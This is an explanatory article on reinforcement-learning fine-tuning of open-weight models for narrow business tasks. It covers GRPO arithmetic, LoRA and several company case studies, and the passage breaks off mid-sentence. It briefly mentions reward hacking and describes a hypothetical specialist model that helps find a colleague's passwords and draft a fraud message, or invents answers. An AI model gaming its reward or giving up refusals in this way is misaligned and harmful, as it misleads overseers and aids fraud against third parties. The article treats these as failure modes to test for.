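# Reinforcement learning on open-weight models for a single business task: cost, speed, lost abilities and safety testing

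## How a company trains an open-weight model on one task

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word, and it uses billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute a probability for each possible next token. Some developers keep the weights private and charge by the token for access through an interface. Users access most frontier models, the strongest general models at a given time, this way. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone the licence allows can download these open-weight models, run them and train them further.

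That last permission matters to a business with one repetitive job, such as reading invoices or sorting support tickets. The company picks a base model, which here means the open-weight model before the company trains it. The publisher has often already tuned this model to follow instructions. The company then trains it on the one job to get a specialist model. The specialist only has to do that job, so it can be far smaller than the frontier model it replaces.

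Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train the model. The model makes its own attempts at the task, something scores each attempt, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

### An assistant that searches a mailbox

In the conference talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Kyle Corbitt (2025) described one such project, ART·E, an assistant that answers questions about a person's email. A typical question is "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" Corbitt co-founded OpenPipe, a company that builds tools for training models.

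The model can read the mailbox only through tools. One tool searches for keywords, another opens an email, and a third submits the final answer. A tool call is text in a fixed format. The model writes it, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. The model writes a search, reads the list of results, opens an email, perhaps searches again, and answers. This complete attempt at the task, including its tool calls, is called a rollout, and the score it receives is its reward.

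OpenPipe started with Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Before training, it performed much worse on this task than the frontier models of the day, but it outperformed them afterwards. The team needed realistic mailboxes for training, which few people will share, so it used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. About 500,000 of the company's emails had become public through the legal proceedings. The team gave a frontier model 20 emails at a time, asked it to write questions a user might plausibly ask whose answers were in those emails, and discarded the ones that sounded unnatural. This left a few thousand questions with known answers.

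A company training a model this way keeps some questions for a held-out test and doesn't use them to train the model or choose between versions of it. The recipe omits questions that the mailbox can't answer. Every question comes from an email, so its answer is somewhere in the mailbox, but real users will sometimes ask about things nobody wrote down.

### Scoring an attempt

The cheapest scorer is a program. If the task is writing code, the program runs tests. If the task is filling in a form, it checks that every field is present and has the right type. If each input has one right answer, such as the total on an invoice, the company can store that answer and compare the model's output with it. Many business tasks can't be scored in these ways. For example, two good replies to a complaint may have hardly a sentence in common, so they have to be scored by a judge model, which is a language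 model that grades another model's output. Lambert (2026) notes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that modern RL setups rely heavily on judge models when no program can check the work.

ART·E has a reference answer for every question, but a plain text comparison would reject a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "the third of March" instead of "March 3". A judge model therefore receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. This is a much narrower task than grading an answer without a reference. Corbitt says the team still had to adjust the judge a few times before it applied the right standard of correctness.

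The reward depended mostly on correctness, with about eight smaller considerations added. The model earned a small bonus for accessing the mailbox fewer times. To encourage honesty, the reward scored a wrong answer much lower than an admission that the model could not find the answer, and a right answer highest. A reward like this is a numerical score for what the company wants. Because training optimizes the score, it can lead to reward hacking, in which an attempt earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

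### Copying answers and learning from attempts

The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. For the mailbox assistant, the examples would be transcripts of good searches, and training would raise the probability of each token in them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two objectives next to each other:

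$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is an output, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that output. Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. In SFT the outputs come from a fixed outside source, $\pi_\beta$, while in RL they come from $\pi$, the model being trained, which is what "on-policy" means. RL also has a factor $A$, the advantage, which measures how an attempt did relative to other attempts at the same input. When $A$ is negative, training lowers the attempt's probability, which SFT on good examples has no way to do. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, a set of answers to students of his course on post-training, calls this a huge difference, because RL learns from its own mistakes and SFT structurally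 cannot.

SFT needs somebody who can do the job well and write it out, while RL needs only a way to tell whether the job got done. Nobody at OpenPipe, for example, had to know the best keywords for finding Sherry's move. But RL can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, whereas SFT can show it something it would never have produced. Many projects therefore use both, first SFT to teach the format and then RL.

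Sampling attempts from the current model rather than the original one can improve training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the RL method described below, compared the two approaches on a small maths model. One version trained on correct answers sampled from the original model, and the other on correct answers sampled from the model as it changed. They performed about equally well early on, but the second was clearly better later, presumably because by then the original model's answers no longer resembled what the trained one would write.

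### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each of several attempts at the same prompt against the group's average. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO doesn't need that network, so it keeps one fewer full set of weights in memory, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

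A step begins with a question from the training set. The model attempts it several times, say eight or sixteen (*DeepSeekMath* used 64). Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ: one searches for "Sherry Portland", another for "moving date". The scorer gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and the training software computes each advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its rewards. Then it changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less so.

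If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would then get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

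Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, which is crude. If the model searches well, opens the right email and then misreads the date, every token gets −1, including those in the good search. The method still works because good searches appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and the difference adds up over thousands of attempts. GRPO also limits how much the training objective can gain from shifting any token's probability in a single update, so that one lucky group does not distort the model. After the update, the model attempts a fresh batch of questions and the process repeats.

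### Groups that teach nothing

If all four attempts succeed, the mean reward is 1, and the differences from it and the standard deviation are all 0. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations set the advantages to zero, and the reward does not change the model. The advantages are also zero if all four attempts fail.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how far this goes. For right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ successes among $G$ attempts, they prove that the update from one question is exactly

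$$g = \sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The term in brackets points from what the failed attempts had in common towards what the successful ones had in common. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With four attempts, it is 0.5 when two succeed, 0.43 when one or three succeed, and 0 when all four succeed or all four fail.

If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Unanimous groups give no training signal. On a question the model gets right half the time, one in eight groups of four is unanimous. On a question it gets right one time in twenty, two thirds of groups of eight are. Bay and Yearick put the unanimous share at 44% for groups of eight across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a public set of maths problems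 with measured success rates. The company pays for all of those attempts. Larger groups are unanimous less often but require more attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the model gets right half the time needs 11 attempts to yield 95% of the signal an unlimited group would give, while one it gets right one time in twenty needs 69. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of useful ones.

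At $p = 0$ no group size helps, so RL with a right-or-wrong reward can improve a base model only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A base model that cannot format a search call, for example, will never reach an answer, and the company has to fix that first with a better prompt or some SFT. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect as a natural curriculum that concentrates learning on questions at the edge of the model's ability.

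When rewards have more than two levels, training can encourage or discourage the same answer, depending on the other attempts in its group. Suppose that in the mailbox task a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1 (invented values, in the order OpenPipe used). In a group with three wrong answers, a single "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1.73, although no attempt was correct. In a group with three right answers, it gets −1.73. Training therefore encourages the model to say "I don't know" on questions it usually gets wrong and discourages it from doing so on questions it usually gets right. This is roughly what a company would want, as long as the training questions include enough that the model cannot answer.

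When all the attempts are right, a small efficiency bonus can affect training as much as the difference between success and failure. Suppose all four attempts are right and two earn an extra 0.05 for using fewer searches. Those two get advantages of +1 and the others get −1, just as if the others had failed. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when nothing else separates the attempts. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and would give the same attempts advantages of ±0.025. The effect of adding a small term to the reward therefore depends on which version the software runs.

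### Training a small part of the model

Adjusting all of a model's weights takes a lot of hardware, because the training software has to store several further numbers for every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ is a tall thin matrix, $A$ a short wide one and $\gamma$ a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds almost 17 million numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, 8,192 numbers in all; rank 16 has sixteen times as many.

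Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives practical reasons to use LoRA. Full training usually takes around ten times as many accelerators (the specialised chips that run these models) as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more. One server can also hold a single base model with many LoRA additions, called adapters, and switch between them, so a company with five narrow tasks does not need five complete models. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

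Training with LoRA can still weaken the model's other abilities. The original weights stay unchanged, but while the adapter is switched on, its weights are used to compute every answer, on every subject.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a small adapter can hold what a model learns through RL because RL provides very little information, roughly one bit per attempt when the reward is right or wrong. One of its maths experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. In the lab's experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full training.

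Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, also found that low ranks work well, but accuracy collapsed at a high rank. They trained Qwen 3 8B with GRPO on very hard maths problems, changing only the rank. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Larger batches did not fix the high-rank runs. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse, but it had searched for the best learning rate in each setting, whereas Kazakov and Javat used one fixed recipe. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to the combined effect of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. For a small company, a low rank seems the safe default, because choosing a higher one as a precaution can make training fail.

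Kazakov and Javat's recipe also failed on two other base models of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, whose best LoRA runs stayed below 3%. They suspect the cause is the amount of text each model was originally trained on. A simpler explanation may be that the models almost never solved a problem, so nearly every group of attempts earned the same reward and gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Thinking Machines Lab did train Llama 3.1 8B successfully, but on easier maths.

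GRPO as first published also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the base model starts with a search half the time and the trained model does so nine times in ten, the divergence for that one choice is about 0.37. If the two models agree, it is 0. The training software multiplies the divergence by a coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) and subtracts the result from the objective, so a change in behaviour improves the objective only if it adds more reward than penalty.

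Many recipes, including Kazakov and Javat's, now leave the penalty out. Lambert accepts the usual justification that the model is less likely to over-fit to a flawed proxy for correctness when the reward measures correctness directly. That justification is weaker when a judge model does the grading, as it will in many businesses. The penalty also compares the two models only on the training prompts. For ART·E those are questions about email, so the penalty does not directly discourage changes in how the model handles a medical question.

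### Suitable tasks and available tools

Corbitt advises companies to write the best prompt they can for an existing model, and see how well it performs, before training anything. This exposes faults in the tools, which are frustrating to find in the middle of a training run, and sets a strong baseline for the trained model to beat. Sometimes the prompted model is good enough that no training is needed.

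The task should come up often, because the effort of training is spread over every later use, and it should look much the same each time. Someone must be able to grade thousands of attempts cheaply, and the base model must already succeed occasionally. Searching a mailbox meets all of these conditions. Writing an annual strategy memo is a poor fit because the task is rare, it changes every year, and directors would grade the result differently.

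Estimates of the commitment required vary widely. Asked when a company should train on its own records, Lambert advises assuming "at least millions or tens of millions" for any meaningful effort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a November demonstration in which Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-4B, on its own. Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training recipes and corrected its errors in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The company says Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. However, the vendor chose the example, and a lower prediction error doesn't show that the model is better at a job. Still, training a narrow adapter on a small model is clearly different from the large programmes Lambert seems to have in mind.

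As of late 2026, a company can rent the training infrastructure from several firms instead of building it. Thinking Machines Lab has run Tinker since October 2025. According to its *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer supplies the data, training code and rewards, and the service manages the hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* divides the work similarly, and the customer also chooses between GRPO and PPO and between LoRA and full training. Fireworks AI sells a comparable platform. OpenPipe's commercial service is now part of Weights & Biases, according to AI Engineer's conference page for the talk *How to Train Your Agent*.

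The open-source tools suit companies that want to keep their data on their own machines. OpenPipe makes the *Agent Reinforcement Trainer* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025), whose current mailbox example uses the newer Qwen 3.6 27B. A company using it runs the attempts in its own program and gives each one a reward. A server then trains the model with GRPO, saves a new LoRA adapter and loads it for the next round of attempts. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, maintains a training library called TRL, and its guide *LoRA Without Regret* covers the low-rank settings. Google released OpenRL as a research preview in June 2026 for companies that run their own computing clusters, and has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (Anthony, *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes*, 2026). SkyRL is suited to much larger models. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents*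 (2026) includes the full script for training a 397-billion-parameter model with it.

None of these services can decide what the reward should be, or notice what else has changed in the model.

### Four separate ways to fail

A specialist model can score well on its held-out test and still have faults that make it unfit for use. These faults require different tests, and a model can have one without the others.

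Forgetting is a partial or complete loss of abilities that the base model had and the training did not target. For example, the mailbox assistant might become worse at arithmetic or at writing German. A company that only uses it to search email may not care about those losses, but it may care if the assistant also becomes worse at presenting answers as tables. The company can check for forgetting by giving the base model and the specialist the same general tasks and comparing the results.

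An out-of-scope request is one the specialist model was not built to handle and should decline or pass on. For example, someone might ask an email assistant for tax advice, or for the date of a meeting that no email mentions. The danger is that the model confidently makes up an answer. This can happen even if the model has lost no ability, because every question in its training had an answer in the mailbox. General ability tests will not catch this, since their questions also have answers.

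Publishers usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud. If the mailbox assistant now agrees to search for a colleague's passwords and draft a convincing message to the bank, and the base model would have refused, its safety behaviour has weakened. This can happen unintentionally, even with perfect accuracy, because a reward for finding things in email includes no penalty for helping someone find what they shouldn't.

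The last fault appears on the trained task, when the inputs change. For example, the company might switch to an email system whose search tool returns results in another format, or buy a firm whose staff write in Portuguese. The model is still answering questions about email, but it starts to get them wrong because some of what it learned was specific to Enron's mailboxes and OpenPipe's search tool. The held-out test can't detect this because its questions came from the same mailboxes as the training questions.

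## Company reports of accuracy, cost and speed

OpenPipe separated ART·E's training and test questions by mailbox. The dataset had about 4,000 questions, according to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of OpenPipe's write-up. OpenPipe used 20 mailboxes for training and 8 for testing, each with at least 5,000 emails. The test therefore measures whether the assistant can search mailboxes it didn't train on, though all 28 came from Enron. Corbitt says Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, while OpenPipe's write-up names GPT-4.1.

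### Accuracy on the mailbox questions

Qwen2.5-14B answered about 40% of the validation questions correctly before training and 96% afterwards. OpenPipe compared the trained model with four frontier models of the time, which received a carefully written prompt but no training on the task: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of these was o3, at 90%.

ART·E failed on 4% of the questions and o3 on 10%, so ART·E made 60% fewer errors. In the talk, Corbitt described this as solving 60% of the errors o3 was making. That claim is slightly stronger than the error rates support, because the two models may have failed on different questions.

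ART·E may also have beaten o3 by only six questions. During training, the team tested the model on 100 questions every 30 steps and stopped when the score levelled off, and the published curve suggests that the 96% comes from those tests. The team also ran 15 training jobs while adjusting the settings. If it used the same 100 questions to choose among them, the final score is slightly too high, because the best of 15 runs owes part of its score to luck.

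OpenPipe also built the reward around the judge model it had used to evaluate the prompted models. ART·E had thousands of attempts to learn what that judge accepts, such as how much detail an answer needs, while o3 had none. This could account for some of the six points. A person could test this by regrading a hundred answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

Each training update used 12 questions with four attempts at each, and the run went through the training questions twice. OpenPipe also tried giving partial credit for intermediate steps, such as finding the right email in the search results, but this did not speed up learning. ZenML suggests that the model was already reaching correct answers often enough to learn from those alone. A rough calculation supports this. At a success rate of 40%, if every question is equally hard, only about 16% of groups of four attempts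 are all right or all wrong, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. The real share was probably higher, since some questions are harder than others, but the model would still have learned something from most groups.

Near the end of training, however, at 96% accuracy, about 85% of groups would be entirely correct, which leaves only small extra rewards, such as the efficiency bonus, to learn from. The average number of turns, meaning exchanges with the mailbox, rose above six while the model was learning to search. It then fell below that of every prompted model, and by the end ART·E averaged almost one turn fewer than o3.

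Corbitt also reports that ART·E invented answers less often than any of the models it was compared with. OpenPipe designed the reward to have this effect, but every test question had an answer in the mailbox, so the result covers only answerable questions.

### The price of a search and of the training

OpenPipe calculated that 1,000 searches cost $55 with OpenAI's o3 and $8 with the smaller o4-mini. The trained model cost roughly a tenth as much as o4-mini, or about 80 cents. These are running costs for one version of the search software at 2025 prices. A company could have saved most of the $55 without training anything, by renting o4-mini and accepting its lower accuracy.

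ART·E answered faster partly because a small model has fewer weights to load from memory and less arithmetic to do for each token, and partly because it searched more efficiently and so accessed the mailbox fewer times. It did not use speculative decoding, in which a helper that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together. Corbitt expects this technique to suit specialist models particularly well, because their output is more predictable and more of the guesses turn out right.

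The final training run took less than a day on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, and cost about $80 in computing time. If all 15 jobs had cost as much, the total would have been about $1,200. The larger expense was about a week of work by an engineer with a lot of experience in machine learning and RL. A company without such a person would probably need longer. Corbitt expects both the effort and the time needed to recover it to keep falling, and said that a year earlier only a big company willing to spend months should have attempted this.

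All four rival models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The six-point lead and the $55 price therefore don't show how ART·E would compare with a model a company could rent today. The rise from 40% to 96% is less affected, because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself. OpenPipe didn't report testing any ability other than searching email, so it is unknown whether Qwen2.5-14B got worse at anything else.

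### Querying financial tables

Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) describes the data company's project with the rLLM team at the University of California, Berkeley. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer financial analysts' questions by looking up data in tables. With 4 billion parameters, the model is less than a third the size of the previous one. It explores the available tables, writes a query in the database language SQL, checks the result and tries again if the query failed.

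According to Snorkel AI, large general models reason well enough for this work but use the tools carelessly. For example, they make up column names or write queries whose results make no sense. The rLLM team therefore trained the small model on simple questions that needed only one table. Judge models scored the attempts. GPT-5-nano, which is small and cheap, handled the easier checks, and larger models handled the complicated ones. A training run used eight H100s and cost less than $500.

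The trained model beat Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger open-weight model from the same family, on Snorkel AI's own finance benchmarks. The announcement doesn't include the larger model's score or the number of test questions, and the full breakdown is in a separate post by the rLLM team. The announcement also reports an internal comparison of training data. The model's first attempt was right 66.3% of the time after training on single-table questions alone, 61.6% after mixing in questions that needed several tables, and 64.8% after training on easy questions before hard ones.

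Oddly, the model scored lower after training on harder questions. With only 4 billion parameters, it may have rarely solved the multi-table questions, so that every attempt in many groups failed and the model learned nothing from them. The judges may also have graded the complicated answers less reliably. The number of test questions is unknown, so the gap between 66.3% and 64.8% could be chance.

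The larger model has about 60 times as many parameters as the small one, but it uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, as the "A22B" in its name indicates. It therefore does between five and six times as much arithmetic per token, though its weights still need about 60 times as much memory. Snorkel AI says the larger model needs a cluster of several servers, but at two bytes per parameter its weights take up 470 gigabytes, which would fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s. The small model needs only one accelerator.

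Snorkel AI adds that a firm with 50,000 analyst queries a month could cut its costs by 90%. This is a projection for a hypothetical customer. The company doesn't report any customer's actual costs or how the training affected the model outside finance. It compared the small model with another open-weight model, so the result doesn't show that the small model would beat the best models available for rent in February 2026.

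### Matching product listings

The most detailed of these reports comes from Enhans, a company in Seoul. In *EPM-RL*, Yu and Seo (2026) trained a model to decide whether two listings from online shops are for the same product, which shops need to know when they track competitors' prices. Two listings for vitamin tablets can be for the same product even if only one says "Swiss-made", but 24 cans of cola with a free cooler bag are a different product from the 24 cans alone.

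The base model was Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-3, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion of them for each token. Enhans had about 12,000 human-labelled pairs of listings from about 500 brands. It used 6,000 for SFT, 4,000 for RL, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the test. For SFT, a larger Nemotron model wrote an explanation for each pair, given the correct label, and the smaller model learned to reproduce it. In RL, half of the available reward was for the correct label, a quarter was for the required format, and a quarter was for the quality of the explanation, as scored by three GPT-5.4 judges.

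The purpose was to keep the work on the company's own machines instead of sending every pair of listings to an outside provider. Training still relied on GPT-5.4, which read the product titles to grade the explanations. A company with confidential inputs would need a judge model it can run itself.

Yu and Seo measured the results in four ways. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's positive decisions that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of true positives that it finds. The F1 score combines the last two:

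$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier | 0.837 | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.737 |
| Prompted model, no training | 0.854 | 0.811 | 0.657 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.863 | 0.976 | 0.548 | 0.702 |
| Trained model after SFT | 0.857 | 0.710 | 0.867 | 0.781 |
| Trained model after SFT and RL | 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.874 | 0.812 |

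Yu and Seo emphasise the last column, where the trained model leads. But its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.5% during the RL stage, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly above both, at 86.3%.

The figures in the last row are also inconsistent. A precision of 0.782 and a recall of 0.874 give an F1 of 0.825, not 0.812. The printed accuracy of 84.5% is even further from what the precision and recall imply. GPT-5.4's row fits a test with 294 positives among 1,000 pairs, in which it found 161 positives, missed 133 and raised 4 false alarms, for an accuracy of 86.3%. The SFT row fits the same number of positives. With 294 positives, the model after RL would have 37 misses and about 72 false alarms, so its accuracy should be about 89%. If 84.5% is correct, its F1 could be at most about 0.79. Depending on which of the printed numbers is wrong, RL either helped this model considerably or did little or nothing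 for it.

The 294 positives are also puzzling because Yu and Seo state that matching pairs make up 70.6% of the data and non-matching pairs 29.4%. Either they swapped the two percentages, or the table measures how well each model detects non-matching pairs. If they swapped the percentages, GPT-5.4 misses nearly half of the true matches, which is how Yu and Seo interpret its low recall. If the table measures detection of non-matching pairs, GPT-5.4 treats nearly half of the different products as identical, and a shop using it would compare its price for 24 cans with a competitor's price for 24 cans and a bag.

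The report is still useful because it gives separate scores for SFT and RL and includes a cheap alternative, RoBERTa-base. This model has about 125 million parameters and can only classify text, yet its accuracy was within two points of the SFT model's. A company whose task has a yes-or-no answer should try such a classifier before it trains a language model with 30 billion parameters.

Yu and Seo also write that their model balances quality and cost better than commercial services do, but they list the lack of a detailed study of cost and speed as a limitation. They tested the model only on Enhans's own listings and did not check its other abilities.

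### How little data is enough

Enhans had 10,000 labelled pairs for training, and OpenPipe had fewer than 4,000 questions. Both are far below the millions of records that Lambert advises companies to assume they need. Sellers of training services advertise that little data is needed. Amazon says its reinforcement fine-tuning service trains models on "a small set of prompts" instead of a traditional large dataset. It added the open-weight models GPT OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B to the service in February 2026. Its technical walkthrough uses GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. These are convenient because a program can check each answer, but they aren't much like a business task.

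Mercor supplies training data made by experts. In January 2026 it reported that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks had nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own benchmark of office work. In February it used about 2,000 tasks to train GLM-4.7, a model with 355 billion parameters. The trained model ranked first on the benchmark's corporate law tasks and fourth overall.

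These figures conflict with Lambert's advice less than they seem to, because 1,000 questions, each attempted many times, can yield tens of thousands of scored examples. The questions also need a reliable way of scoring the answers, which ordinary business records usually lack. For example, a company may have a million old support tickets but no record of which replies were good. Writing and checking 1,000 good tasks is expensive, particularly when the work requires lawyers.

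Real users' requests vary more than 1,000 examples can, and a score on questions similar to those examples won't show how a model handles requests unlike them. Neither Amazon's walkthrough nor Mercor's account of the January result includes a test of whether the models got worse at other tasks.

### A customer-service model with a large team behind it

Intercom sells customer-service software and an AI agent called Fin that answers other businesses' customers. In March 2026 it replaced the model that wrote Fin's answers, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0, with a model it had trained, Apex 1.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* states that nearly all English chat and email conversations had already moved to the new model. Fin was handling over two million conversations a week.

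Intercom built Apex from an open-weight model that it won't name. It told VentureBeat only that the model has hundreds of billions of parameters, many times more than the other models here except Mercor's. Intercom trained the model on years of its own customer-service data and used RL with rewards based on whether real conversations had resolved the customer's problem.

Apex resolved 73.1% of issues without a human stepping in. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Fin's developer page advertises the two-point lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 as a "2.8% higher resolution rate", which is two divided by 71.1. At two million conversations a week, two points would mean about 40,000 more resolved issues each week. Neither Intercom nor VentureBeat says how many conversations the comparison used.

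Resolution rates also depend heavily on which conversations are counted. Fin's average across customers was 67% at the time, and some large customers reached 75%. Intercom highlights a gaming company whose rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, but Intercom chose that example, and the comparison is with Sonnet 4.0, which is older than the three models in the benchmark. The two-point lead better indicates what the training achieved against the strongest alternatives.

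Intercom reports that Apex reduces hallucinations, or invented statements, by 65% compared with Sonnet 4.6, which has the lowest resolution rate of the three rivals. According to Fin's developer page, Apex also hallucinates less than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, but the page doesn't give the margins. A buyer who sees the 65% next to the resolution figures could easily assume that it applies to all three rivals.

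VentureBeat reports that Apex responds in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next fastest model. According to Fin's page, the 0.6 seconds is the difference in time to the first token, so the gap for a complete answer may be larger or smaller. Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model, but Fin's customers don't receive this saving directly because they still pay $0.99 for each resolved issue. This pricing also gives Intercom a financial interest in how it defines "resolved".

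A small company can't copy this project. Intercom had expanded its AI group from about 6 people to 60 over three years, and it says in its announcement that even an elite team could not repeat the result without Intercom's private data and tests. The extra 40,000 resolutions a week would bring in roughly $2 million a year, which wouldn't pay for 60 specialists, so covering the group's cost also depends on lower running costs and on everything else the group builds.

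The company has since changed its name to Fin, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*, and has released Apex 2.0. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than with Apex 1.0. It attributes the improvement to a stronger base model and new training data, so part of the gain would have come from waiting for a better open-weight model. These figures don't compare Apex 2.0 with other companies' models. Fin does make such a comparison for a separate model that handles requests with several steps, saying it had 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer major hallucinations than Sonnet 5.

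Apex works alongside several smaller models. A classifier decides when to hand a conversation to a human, and Fin says it is over 98% accurate. Another model, with 14 billion parameters, summarises the customer's problem. Fin says it is 12.5% cheaper than a frontier model for that job, a much smaller saving than the tenfold differences in other reports. None of Fin's or Intercom's figures cover abilities outside customer service. That may matter little to Fin, which controls every prompt Apex receives, but it matters to companies that spend at least $250,000 a year, because they can apply to build their own products on Apex.

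### Who publishes these reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. OpenPipe makes training tools, Snorkel AI and Mercor sell data, Amazon rents out the computers, and Intercom is paid for each issue Apex resolves. Their numbers may still be accurate, and OpenPipe published its code and data so that others could check the work. But these commercial interests influence which projects the public hears about, because a company has little reason to write about a month of training that produced a model no better than a well-prompted one.

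One of the few exceptions is a personal project, *Trained Qwen to Write Clojure Better Than GPT-5.4 (Kinda)* (Balić, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models to write code in Clojure, a programming language. After SFT, a 30-billion-parameter version scored 83.8%, against 64% for GPT-5.4. Adding RL with extra points for partial progress lowered the best achievable score. The 83.8% counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts works, which is suitable when a program can test all 16 but overstates accuracy for someone who sees only one. This measure may also partly explain why RL lowered the score, since RL tends to make a model's attempts more alike, which reduces the chance that at least one succeeds.

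Because such failures are rarely published, a company can't use the successes to estimate how likely its own project is to work. The successes do show that a few hundred dollars of computing time can be enough to train a small model to match much larger ones on a narrow task. ART·E is the clearest case, since its score before training is public.

Vendors can report results better, as Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (November 2026) shows. It compares specialised versions of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it describes as the models most teams use. Noeri used other companies' benchmarks, ran most tests three times and reported a margin of error and a cost per task. On PRBench, Scale AI's set of finance and law questions, Noeri's best version scored 66.0% at 13 cents a task, while Opus 5.5 at its best scored 55.4% at 52 cents.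 On ServiceNow's benchmark of business operations, the scores were 50.4% at 2 cents for Noeri and 35.8% at 39 cents for Opus 5.5.

These differences are much larger than the margins of error, and the rival models were current. But Noeri's method changes the training data, the model and the surrounding software at once. Better tools and instructions could account for much of the improvement, and they might have helped Opus 5.5 too. To learn what the training contributed, Noeri would have to run the rivals and the DeepSeek model without Noeri's training, all with the same improved software.

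Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, trained an open-weight model with RL to find bugs. It tested the model first on held-out tasks from the same source as the training data, then on bugs its staff had collected from Cognition's own code, which was not used in training. Most of the other companies could easily have added a similar second test. Both tests covered only bug-finding, so they couldn't measure whether the model had lost other abilities.

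## Cost and latency: measurements and break-even arithmetic

OpenPipe's figure of about 80 cents per 1,000 searches covers only running a finished model. A company that trains its own model also pays for the engineer's time and the training runs, including the failed ones, and has to build the reward and the tests. Once the model is in use, the company has to keep checking its answers and retrain when the task changes or when it wants to switch to a better base model.

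The company pays most of these costs up front and recovers them a little at a time, on each request it no longer sends to a rented model. The break-even volume is the number of tasks after which it has recovered everything:

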